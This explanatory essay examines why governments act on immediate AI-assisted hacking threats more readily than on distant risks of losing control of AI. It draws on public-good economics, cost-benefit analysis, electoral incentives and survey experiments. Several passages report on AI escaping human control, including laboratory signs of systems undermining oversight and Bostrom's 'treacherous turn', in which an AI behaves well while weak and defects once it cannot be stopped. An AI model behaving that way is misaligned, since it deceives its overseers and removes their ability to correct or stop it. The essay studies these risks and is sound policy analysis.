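# Why governments find a distant existential threat from AI harder to act on than an immediate security threat

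## The claim and what it compares

Governments receive two kinds of warning about artificial intelligence (AI). Some concern harm that is already happening or probably will soon, such as hackers using AI to break into computer networks. Others concern AI systems that may one day escape human control, with consequences for everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later. Several scholars argue that governments act far more readily on threats from hackers, terrorists and rival states than on the prospect of losing control of AI, and that the size of the dangers does not explain the difference.

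In a 2013 paper on threats to humanity of every kind, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that preventing a catastrophe for all humanity benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Much of the comparison with national security comes from scholars of international relations, some of whom study securitisation, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a matter of survival that justifies exceptional measures.

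### Two warnings side by side

If hackers used AI tools to break into several hospitals and water companies, the damage would show within hours. After a cyber incident in October 2026, a large hospital system in New Mexico sent ambulances elsewhere and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). The article did not attribute the incident to AI, but the disruption to patients would have been the same if AI had been involved. In August 2026, a US government advisory did warn of hackers using AI-generated tools to attack the small industrial computers that run pumps at energy and water companies. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes the agencies: "This is not a theoretical risk — it is an active threat."

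Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that superintelligence was coming soon. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to it. A warning like this concerns a future threat, so there are no casualties to report, and the threat depends on several things that may or may not happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by an international group of experts, gives three conditions for AI to escape control: systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. In February 2026 the experts saw early signs of the relevant abilities, but below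 the level needed to escape control. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cited AI systems that had used limited abilities of this sort in certain scenarios. It still classed the findings as evidence about components, not as evidence that any current system could cause a full loss of control.

| | AI-assisted break-ins at hospitals or utilities | Warning that future AI may escape human control |
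|---|---|---|
| Timing | Under way, or likely within months | Unknown; experts disagree about whether as well as when |
| Victims | Particular patients, customers and staff | Potentially everyone, including people not yet born |
| Attacker | Criminals or a foreign state | Usually none; the danger comes from the technology and from choices about building and releasing it |
| Precedent | Many earlier intrusions | Laboratory demonstrations of parts of the behaviour |
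| Responsible agency | In the United States, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | No agency with a long-settled duty to respond; bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test for relevant abilities |
| Who gains from prevention | Mostly the country, company or hospital that pays for it | Every country and later generations, whether or not they paid |

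Some of these contrasts are less clear than they look in the table. On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned of AI-assisted campaigns against government and other critical sectors, but it named no culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). A threat can therefore count as "having an attacker" before anyone is identified, as long as everyone knows somebody is responsible, because investigators can then look for them. Loss of control can also have culprits, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* includes the possibility that people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

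The difference in the row on who gains is also a matter of degree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, points out that stopping AI-assisted hacking takes some international cooperation. But a water company that secures its own pumps keeps most of the benefit even if no other country acts.

The comparison also makes the claim look stronger than it is, because it sets an event against a forecast, and anyone would expect governments to act more readily on the event. But governments do spend heavily on some forecasts, buying weapons and training armies for wars that may never come, so distance and uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. A possible war has precedents, a likely opponent, and a ministry whose job is to prepare for it. Loss of control over AI has little of this, which is a reason to examine each feature separately before deciding which of them matters.

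### The terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term covers any danger that could end this way, whatever its cause. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2017) counted nuclear war and engineered pandemics as existential risks, along with catastrophes from emerging technologies.

*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in practically every field of thought. This is close to Bostrom's definition, which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes. In the US, the term now has a second, official meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the language of federal agencies. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI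 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that the order did not change the technology's legal definition. A US document that refers to super intelligence may therefore have nothing to do with Bostrom's subject. For example, when the FBI wrote in December of "SI-enabled campaigns", it meant hackers using existing AI tools.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Experts disagree about what it includes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on systems that actively escape control, and treats separately the case in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making decisions themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* counts both. The choice has political consequences, because if people hand over decisions gradually, there is no particular day on which anyone would raise an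 alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects even the dangerous forms to emerge gradually. Loss of control need not be an existential catastrophe, since the scenarios vary in severity, and only some experts find extinction plausible.

An *immediate security threat* is a danger that is present or expected soon, with identifiable victims and usually an identifiable attacker. AI can be the weapon in such a threat, as it is in the break-ins. A government may therefore be very worried about AI and do a great deal about it while doing almost nothing about loss of control.

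### The argument in steps

Put in order, the claim runs like this:

1. **Prevention has to begin early.** Once people can no longer stop a system, it is too late to work out how to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that managing the risk could take substantial preparation in advance, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the commitment that safety cooperation needs at years or decades.
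2. **The benefits fall across the whole world and many generations.** Prevention is a global public good, something that benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay. The Future of Humanity Institute concluded that individual nations will tend to underinvest in it.
3. **Officials answer to the voters of today.** People in other countries and people not yet born have no vote. A new government can also drop what the last one started. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of President Biden's 2023 order, which required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government and which President Trump rescinded.
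4. **The danger lacks a precedent and an enemy.** Officials cannot point to the last time it happened, and security agencies have nobody to pursue.
5. **So attention and money go to immediate security threats.** In June 2026, for instance, Trump signed an order that told agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes.

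The claim depends mostly on the need for early prevention. If governments could safely wait until an AI system had begun to escape, the danger would by then have victims and a date, and they could treat it like any other emergency. Someone who expects clear warnings early enough to act can accept all the points about voters and public goods and still see no great problem.

The spread of benefits, officials' short time horizons and the absence of an enemy would each push governments to neglect the distant threat, even without the other two. This makes the claim robust but hard to test, because any one of these pressures would produce the same neglect. Rivalry between states is a fourth pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may be reluctant to adopt safety measures that slow their own AI development if they think others are not doing the same.

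The Future of Humanity Institute observed that such catastrophes are improbable in any one year but that small probabilities accumulate. A hypothetical risk of 0.2% a year comes to about 0.8% over a four-year term of office and about 18% over a century. A busy minister might reasonably give a 0.8% risk very low priority, so twenty-five governments in a row could each defensibly leave the matter to the next.

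### Believing, ranking and acting

A government may do nothing about a danger because its officials do not believe in it, because they believe in it but rank it below other things, or because they rank it high but lack the money, legal powers or foreign partners to act. These cases look much the same from outside, and people who write about AI policy often confuse them. An issue's *salience* is how high people rank it among the problems that matter to them, which is distinct from whether they agree that it is a problem.

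Governments find the distant threat harder to act on partly because policymakers doubt it is real. Brookings wrote in 2025 that policymakers were inclined to dismiss existential risk from AI as overblown and speculative. The Institute for Security and Technology found in 2026 that people in AI policy often saw loss of control as close to science fiction.

Somewhat unexpectedly, polling on salience doesn't show that American voters rank security above AI. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a long-running poll, asks Americans to name the country's top problem in their own words. In the results to September 2026, 1% named advancing technology, while terrorism and national security each drew less than 1%. An open question about a single top problem is a crude measure, and a low score doesn't mean that people are unconcerned. But the agencies that warned water companies in August evidently didn't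 need the public to rank hacking first before they acted, because they had a mandate, staff and an attack to respond to.

A study of African governments shows that belief in a risk, the priority given to it and action on it can differ. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026, together with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union. All fourteen strategies put heavy emphasis on economic development. The study rated six of them low on safety and only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, high. Where governments did discuss risk, they focused overwhelmingly on near-term harms such as disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and lost jobs, and paid little attention to the concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable systems.

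Iluobe and Selvan point out that near-term harms are easier to see and that deepfakes often harm politicians personally. They also suspect that the safety language in the strategies goes beyond what the responsible institutions could carry out, so even stated concern may not become action. The sample is small and consists of what governments chose to publish, so it is better evidence of their priorities than of their conduct. It also fits a more charitable reading, that a government short of hospitals and electricity may be right to use its limited capacity to provide them. The researchers take this reading seriously but find it incomplete.

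### Whose behaviour needs explaining

"Governments" is shorthand for several political actors, and different explanations apply to different actors. Voters decide how much an issue matters at elections, so arguments about vivid harm and distant consequences apply mainly to them. Legislators and executives (presidents, prime ministers and their cabinets) control laws and budgets, and the electoral calendar affects them most directly. Security agencies work from mandates and past cases, so the lack of a precedent or an enemy is a practical obstacle for them, whatever the public thinks. In dealing with one another, states are tempted to leave the burden to others and fear that a rival will overtake them.

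Separating the actors matters because a remedy for one may not help another. If a campaign persuaded every voter in one country that loss of control was the most important issue, the government would still have to justify slowing its own companies while foreign ones carried on. A treaty could ease that concern without making it any clearer to the security agencies which office should take charge.

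### What the claim leaves open

What moves governments to act does not settle how large the danger is. They may be neglecting a grave danger because politics handles it badly, or they may have sensibly put aside a remote one. Some philosophers think that governments have, if anything, paid too much attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes a central argument for existential risk from AI, that capable systems would tend to seek power. It cites the international summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023 and a 2024 California bill as signs of a policy interest that the arguments do not yet support.

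The lack of a precedent is the hardest feature to interpret because it makes the danger difficult to present to a budget committee and also leaves the committee without the evidence that would normally justify spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for better evidence may leave society exposed. If an official hesitates over loss of control, the hesitation alone does not show whether the official has the bias that the claim describes or is reading thin evidence correctly.

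## Bostrom's argument: prevention benefits everyone, so nobody pays for it

Bostrom makes his version of the public-good argument in a few paragraphs of his 2013 paper, under the heading "Barriers to thought and action". He had just argued that reducing existential risk is a dominant priority on many moral theories and an important one on many others. He then tries to explain why academics had nonetheless written remarkably little about it compared with topics he thought less important. He mentions superintelligence there only in a list of examples, beside advanced nanotechnology and totalitarianism. He says almost nothing about armies or police, although his reasoning easily extends to them.

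### Who receives the benefit

Bostrom classifies safety from existential catastrophe as a global public good. A country that pays for it cannot stop others from benefiting, and one person's safety does not reduce anyone else's. He concludes that such safety will be undersupplied even where a large nation could provide it, because that nation would capture only a small part of the value.

Counter-terrorism is also a public good, since a government can't protect only the citizens who paid their taxes. But most of the people who benefit live under that government, which can tax them to pay for it, whereas no authority can tax everyone who benefits when one country makes AI safer.

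Bostrom argues that existential safety is more likely to be undersupplied than many other global public goods because most of the people who would benefit have not been born. As a result, "even a world state may capture only a small fraction of the benefits". He writes that people who may exist later would gladly pay the present generation enormous sums for a little more effort, but they cannot make the offer.

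A made-up example separates the two problems. Suppose a measure costs 10 and is worth 100 to people now alive. A country with 4% of them, roughly the United States' share, gains 4, so it declines to pay 10, although the world would gain 90 on net. Now suppose the only available measure costs 200 and is worth 10,000 to all generations together, but still only 100 to people now alive. Even a world state would refuse it if it counted only the living.

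| Who decides | Benefit counted | If the measure costs 10 | If the measure costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country with 4% of living people | 4 | Declines | Declines |
| A world state that counts only the living | 100 | Pays | Declines |
| Someone who counts all generations | 10,000 | Pays | Pays |

A treaty that made every country pay in proportion to its population could solve the first problem, since the country with 4% of the population would pay 0.4 and gain 4. In the second problem, the people with the most to gain are not yet alive and cannot sign a treaty, so solving it requires people alive today to care enough about them to pay on their behalf.

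The second problem also depends on the contested moral view that it is a great loss if future people never exist. A reader who rejects that view can ignore the bottom row of the table. The first problem doesn't depend on a moral view, because it assumes only that governments look after their own citizens.

### Barriers that better cost-sharing would not remove

Bostrom lists further reasons why governments might do too little even if they agreed to share the cost. One is scope insensitivity, the tendency of moral feeling to grow far more slowly than the number of people at stake, which psychologists have studied in experiments. Bostrom expects it to be especially strong for very large numbers. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that people who would never hurt a child can hear about human extinction and say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. In the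 example, an official might understand that 10,000 is a hundred times 100 and feel no more urgency about the larger number.

Another barrier is that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. Governments usually improve safety after something goes wrong, by limiting the damage and changing the rules to make a repeat less likely. A hospital that loses its records to hackers, for example, can buy better backups. To prevent extinction, governments would have to anticipate the danger, win support for action against a harm that is still hypothetical, and get the precautions right the first time. Bostrom doubts that many institutions could do this consistently. He also warns that clumsy attempts could backfire, partly because people could exploit speculative fears for their own ends.

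Bostrom also feared that too much new research money would go to relatively minor risks that an established discipline already knows how to study, or to disasters that would be terrible but are unlikely to end humanity's future. The same could easily happen with AI. A ministry with a new budget for AI safety might spend most of it on defending networks against hackers, because it already employs people who can do that and can count the attacks they stop.

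Bostrom compares existential risk with security threats most directly in a note, where he considers a way to raise concern about existential risk without making society more fearful overall. People would worry more about existential risk and less about smaller dangers, such as a terrorist attack or a natural disaster that kills a few thousand, so total concern would stay roughly constant. This assumes that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide among dangers, which may be wrong. A series of AI-assisted break-ins might make people more worried about every danger from AI, including the distant ones. Politicians would also find the suggestion very hard to adopt, since it means telling voters to care less about people who have recently died.

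Bostrom saw some reasons for optimism. The key ideas were new in 2013, which partly explained the delay in acting on them. He also saw a long historical trend towards larger political units, which might make cooperation easier. He thought a major catastrophe that humanity survived might one day boost the cause, though he called this the worst possible way to concentrate minds.

### What Bostrom added about AI

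*Superintelligence* (2014) applied this reasoning to AI and identified a further obstacle to learning by trial and error. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak, because people would shut it down if it misbehaved, and stops behaving well once nobody can stop it. A long record of good conduct would then be poor evidence of safety, and each uneventful year would make people who warn of the danger look more foolish.

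In the book, Bostrom also predicted that governments would try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to superintelligence, because of what it would mean for their security. He thus expected them to take an interest in the technology eventually, but as a source of power, which is different from paying to make it safe for everyone. His proposed remedy was a shared principle that developers should create superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

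In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assumed that superintelligence would arrive and asked what good policy would then require. One of their concerns was "risk externalities", the risks an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. They gave the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear her share of the danger. Bostrom's 2013 concern was that countries would fail to pay for safety that benefits one another, whereas here a country or company creates a danger and others bear much of it. Bostrom and colleagues concluded that fairness requires giving everyone exposed to the risk a reasonable share of the benefits if things go well.

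They also worried that developers racing to be first would cut their safety research and refuse delays for testing. If coordination was at risk of failing catastrophically, they wanted some actor to be able to stabilise the situation in time, perhaps through intensive surveillance or strict control of dangerous knowledge. They called this "conditional stabilization". Such a capacity would take a long time to build. They noted that well-considered international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to develop, while the technology might change much faster.

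*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) discusses this need for control at greater length. Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, an online summary of the article, quotes his definitions of both terms. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. The default condition includes states' limited ability to stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world's limited ability to solve coordination problems. One of his cases is another example of the public-good problem, in which a dangerous process is profitable but its harms fall on the whole world and are hard to regulate.

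The remedy in that article is much stronger policing within countries and much stronger governance between them. In the 2013 example, prevention required only money, and one generous country could have paid for everyone. A country cannot so easily buy other countries' compliance. Its own citizens may also regard the surveillance as a harm in itself, so a voter could accept Bostrom's whole account of the danger and still reject the remedy.

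### What living people would want

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence, which might kill everyone but might also cure most diseases and ageing. He takes the position of the decision-maker in the middle row of the table, who counts only people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, so he compares the choice to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition considering a dangerous operation, rather than to Russian roulette.

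The simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

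This figure leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. A second model includes that option, with the risk falling by a fixed proportion each year while people continue to die. According to the tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is zero when the initial risk is 5%, about eight months when it is 20%, and 9.4 years when it is 50%.

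Under the formula behind these results, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the speed at which the risk falls (about 0.105 when it drops by 10% a year). With these numbers, the threshold is about 19%, so a planner who cared only about the life expectancy of living people would go ahead with superintelligence once the chance of killing them all had fallen to that level.

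That number probably makes waiting look more harmful than it is. A constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Using the lower rate in the same formula reduces the stopping point to about 6%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because today's population would age during a long wait and die at a faster rate. Other assumptions also affect the answer. If people value later years less, by 3% for each year of delay, the best wait in the 20% case rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life afterwards would also be twice as good, the best wait falls to zero.

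In a more elaborate version, safety work goes fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study the real thing. So the best plan is often to get there quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For instance, a national security exemption could push the work into the military, and some members of an international agreement might be tempted to cheat in secret.

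The 2026 paper adds to the 2013 argument that prevention can make many living people worse off when it takes the form of delay. The prevention in the table was something governments buy, like research, and living people always gained from it, even if they gained too little to pay for it. With delay, the old and the seriously ill lose the most, while future generations lose hardly anything. Bostrom had pointed out in 2003 that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk. A government might therefore reject a long pause because it has correctly worked out what its present citizens would gain and lose.

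This was not an entirely new thought for him. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the 2014 book, lists the point that concern for existing people favours speed. The physicist Damon Binder reached a related result. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger ones. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

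In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Commenters under the paper's online version argued more specifically that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, and many want humanity to continue. If so, the 100 in the middle row is too low, because part of the future's value is already value to people who can vote.

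Bostrom replied that he was only working out the consequences of the narrow view, not defending it as correct. He thought actual governments were narrower still, since they care relatively little about foreigners. A critic pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste as cases where governments plan for people not yet born. Bostrom answered that states spend much less on these than on amenities for the present population. Neither had a measurement that would settle the question, but Bostrom's claim is more modest because it requires only that governments heavily favour living citizens, which they can do while still caring somewhat about the future.

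### The objection from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

If governments favour living citizens, advocates of prevention might do well to argue from those citizens' interests, as Shulman and Thornley do in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They think a policy built on the overwhelming importance of future generations would demand sacrifices that no democracy could sustain. They also think such a policy is unnecessary, because the methods the US government already uses to assess road safety and pollution rules would justify far more spending on preventing catastrophes.

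Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, so they put the average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

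They then consider a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, cut the risk for the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
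3. The lowest value that the US Department of Transportation places on saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year, as if the whole benefit arrived at the end of the decade, reduces this to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

The package passes the cost-benefit test even without counting benefits to people in other countries or people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious inputs. With the numbers they consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

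The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They offer it as a plausible judgement and acknowledge that they lack the space to defend it fully. The reduction is only about a twentieth of the total risk they start from, but someone who thinks the total is twenty times smaller than Ord's estimates suggest would have to believe that the package removes the danger almost completely.

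The package also includes little spending on AI. Of the roughly $320 billion itemised, about $300 billion is for pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The headline result could therefore hold even if the AI money achieved nothing. But if cutting the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans, then $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself by lowering that chance by about 1 in 65,000. A sceptic could doubt even that, perhaps because nobody knows which safety research will work. But the reduction needed is so small that an official could not dismiss the spending just by saying that the danger is improbable.

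Shulman and Thornley also address the bottom row of the table. Some measures, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, do little for people alive today and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But citizens may be willing to pay something to protect humanity's future, and the government can count that willingness as a benefit. If each American would give $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect the gains from further spending to shrink quickly, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test. They argue that a government that served its living citizens well would achieve almost as much for later generations as one devoted to those generations.

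### If one country gains enough to pay alone

In the made-up example, the country with 4% of the world's people declined to pay, but in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, a country of about that size should pay. The results differ because the two measures have different ratios of benefit to cost. A country with a share *s* of the benefits gains by acting alone when *s* times the total benefit exceeds the cost. If its share is 4%, the total benefit must be more than 25 times the cost. The ratio was 10 in the example, and it is about 40 for Shulman and Thornley's package if people everywhere value their lives at the American figure.

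So the public-good argument implies that large countries will fund only the most cost-effective measures, not that nobody will pay for anything. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. Small countries will leave nearly everything to others, since a state with 0.5% of the world's people would need a global benefit-to-cost ratio of 200 to justify paying for a measure alone.

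A large country might also hold back from funding a measure that it would be willing to fund alone. If the United States and China would each gain by paying for the same safety research, each would gain more if the other paid for it first. This obstacle is weaker than the one Bostrom describes, because a country convinced that nobody else would act would still have reason to fund the research itself.

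The kind of prevention matters more. Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole world, but that avoiding an arms race may require every state to take part, since a single defector could cancel the benefit. Safety research is more like the asteroid defence, at least if other developers adopt the results. But as in an arms race, a country that holds back alone from building a dangerous system may gain nothing if others carry on, and it gives up whatever the technology would have brought. The AI measures in Shulman and Thornley's package are research and governance work, so their figures are no evidence that restraint by one country would pay for itself.

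Free-riding by other countries cannot explain why governments neglect research and other cheap measures, as the case of pandemic prevention shows. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. On that basis, it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year to lower the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, a reduction they think is easily achievable. Every voter remembered COVID-19, and the benefit to Americans alone would have covered the cost of prevention. Yet a proposed $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention dropped out of President Biden's main spending bill before it became law, and another act included only about $2 billion in new money.

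Shulman and Thornley's explanation is that the public-good problem also exists within each country. Almost everyone would benefit from a safer world, but a person who works for one carries much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians and regulators likewise have little to gain from championing a measure whose success nobody will notice. A few billion dollars for AI safety research would then go unspent because no official has a reason to propose it this year, even if the benefits to the country would exceed the cost.

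## Distance in time: elections, discounting and shrinking forecasts

Distance in time can discourage governments from spending on AI safety in two ways. First, politicians must spend the money now, while their successors get any credit. An official who has no reason to propose such spending this year might have one if the danger were due before the next election. Second, people in general give a harm less weight the later it will come. Both are called short-termism, but either can exist without the other. A minister who cares about 2050 as much as about next week still has to win the next election, and a dictator who never faces an election may care very little about 2050.

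### Who pays and who gets the credit

Suppose a government spends heavily on a safety measure that takes ten years to show results. If elections come every four years, it must fight at least two before then, and voters in those elections can see the cost but not the benefit. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* lists these election incentives among the causes of short-termism, along with short budget windows and a media cycle that pushes politicians to react quickly. These pressures would affect even a well-informed politician who sincerely cared about the future. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, was unsure how much of the problem they explain.

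Voters contribute to the problem by judging governments on recent events. In a talk early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the philosopher Tyler John said that speculating about the future is hard, so people look at what has just happened instead, which gives politicians a reason to produce visible gains before polling day. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found that American voters mean to judge a president on economic growth over the whole term but rely on the election year because they remember it more easily. The bias disappeared when the researchers gave people the figure for the whole term.

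The best-known evidence on prevention comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US government spending on disasters with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A president who wanted only votes would therefore fund relief rather than preparation.

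The voters may have had good reasons. They can see relief arrive, but a town that didn't flood might have stayed dry anyway, and the preparedness budget might have gone to a well-connected contractor. Either way, the president's incentives are the same. AI safety is probably a harder case than flood defence, because people at least know what a flood is and roughly how a wall stops it.

Voters do sometimes accept long-term investment. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) used a survey experiment to find out why people prefer policies that bring benefits sooner. They found that people mostly doubted the later benefits would arrive, partly because they didn't trust politicians to keep to the plan. There was little sign that people were simply impatient.

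Canada offers an example of voters tolerating a long-term plan. In the late 1990s its government began raising pension contributions from under 6% of covered earnings to 9.9%, largely to build up a fund for people who would retire decades later, and the governing party won the next election in 2000. That result is weak evidence that voters accepted the plan, since they had many other things to consider. A worker paying into a pension also expects to draw one and can look up how much the fund holds, while someone who pays for AI safety has no similar figure to check.

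### What discounting predicts

Discounting shrinks a future loss by a fixed proportion for each year of delay. At a yearly rate *r*, a loss *L* that is *t* years away counts as *L* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. At 5% a year, a loss of 100 counts as 23 if it is thirty years away and 86 if it is three years away. So if forecasts of dangerous AI shrink from thirty years to three, concern should rise almost fourfold, even though the danger is no larger or more likely.

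Economists commonly discount money at around 5% a year, but people asked about saving lives have given much higher rates. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, cites a study in which people discounted lives saved twenty years later at 25% a year and lives saved a century later at 8% a year. At those rates, saving 100 lives in twenty years is worth about as much as saving one today, and saving 100 lives in a century is worth about a twentieth as much as saving one today. Some of this discounting is probably doubt of the kind Jacobs and Matthews found, since a promise to save lives in 2125 is hard to believe. Whatever the cause, a shorter forecast should make a great difference to people who discount this steeply.

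Unlike discounting, the electoral incentive doesn't change smoothly with distance in time. The table below assumes four-year terms and a warning that arrives at a random point in one of them.

| Years until the harm | Weight of a loss of 100, at 5% a year | Chance that an election comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 | 100% |
| 10 | 61 | 100% |
| 3 | 86 | 75% |
| 1 | 95 | 25% |

When a forecast of catastrophe shrinks from thirty years to ten, the discounted loss more than doubles, but a politician who thinks only about the next election has no more reason to act than before. Even if the forecast is three years, an election will probably come first. Each government can leave the danger to the next, as governments have repeatedly done with nuclear risk, until there is little time left to prevent it.

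### An experiment with three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date makes people more concerned. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text saying that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in a wide range of professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each of these groups was given a different arrival date for this "transformative AI": 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no timeline.

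Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated how worried they were about losing work and how strongly they supported various policies. If people discounted at 5% a year, a job loss in 2026 should have mattered about five times as much to them as the same loss in 2060.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports the main results of Menon and Zhang's article in *The Journal of Politics*. Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies.

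UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that when each forecast was considered separately, only the 2060 one significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that the question was about losing jobs within the next decade. That makes the result very strange, because a machine that arrives in 2060 can't take jobs before 2034. The result may be partly chance, since the researchers compared several groups on several questions. The finding that the forecasts didn't affect policy support is more secure. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison of groups that size could miss a slight effect but probably not one as large as discounting would predict.

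Menon and Zhang note that their results fit a larger body of research, which finds that people who feel closer to a risk aren't necessarily more supportive of policies against it.

### Why an early date may be less believable

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than 2026. Someone in 2024 could see that their office had hardly changed and conclude that it would still be there in two years.

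If that is right, a nearer date has two opposite effects. It raises the weight people give to the harm and lowers the probability they assign to the forecast. Suppose that a voter gives a 60% chance to a forecast of disaster in thirty years. At 5% a year, a loss of 100 then counts as about 14, which is 60% of 23. If the same voter gives only a 10% chance to a forecast of disaster in three years, the loss counts as about 9. For the nearer date to cause more concern, the voter must find it at least 27% as believable as the distant one. (This ignores the chance that the disaster comes later than forecast, which would narrow the gap.)

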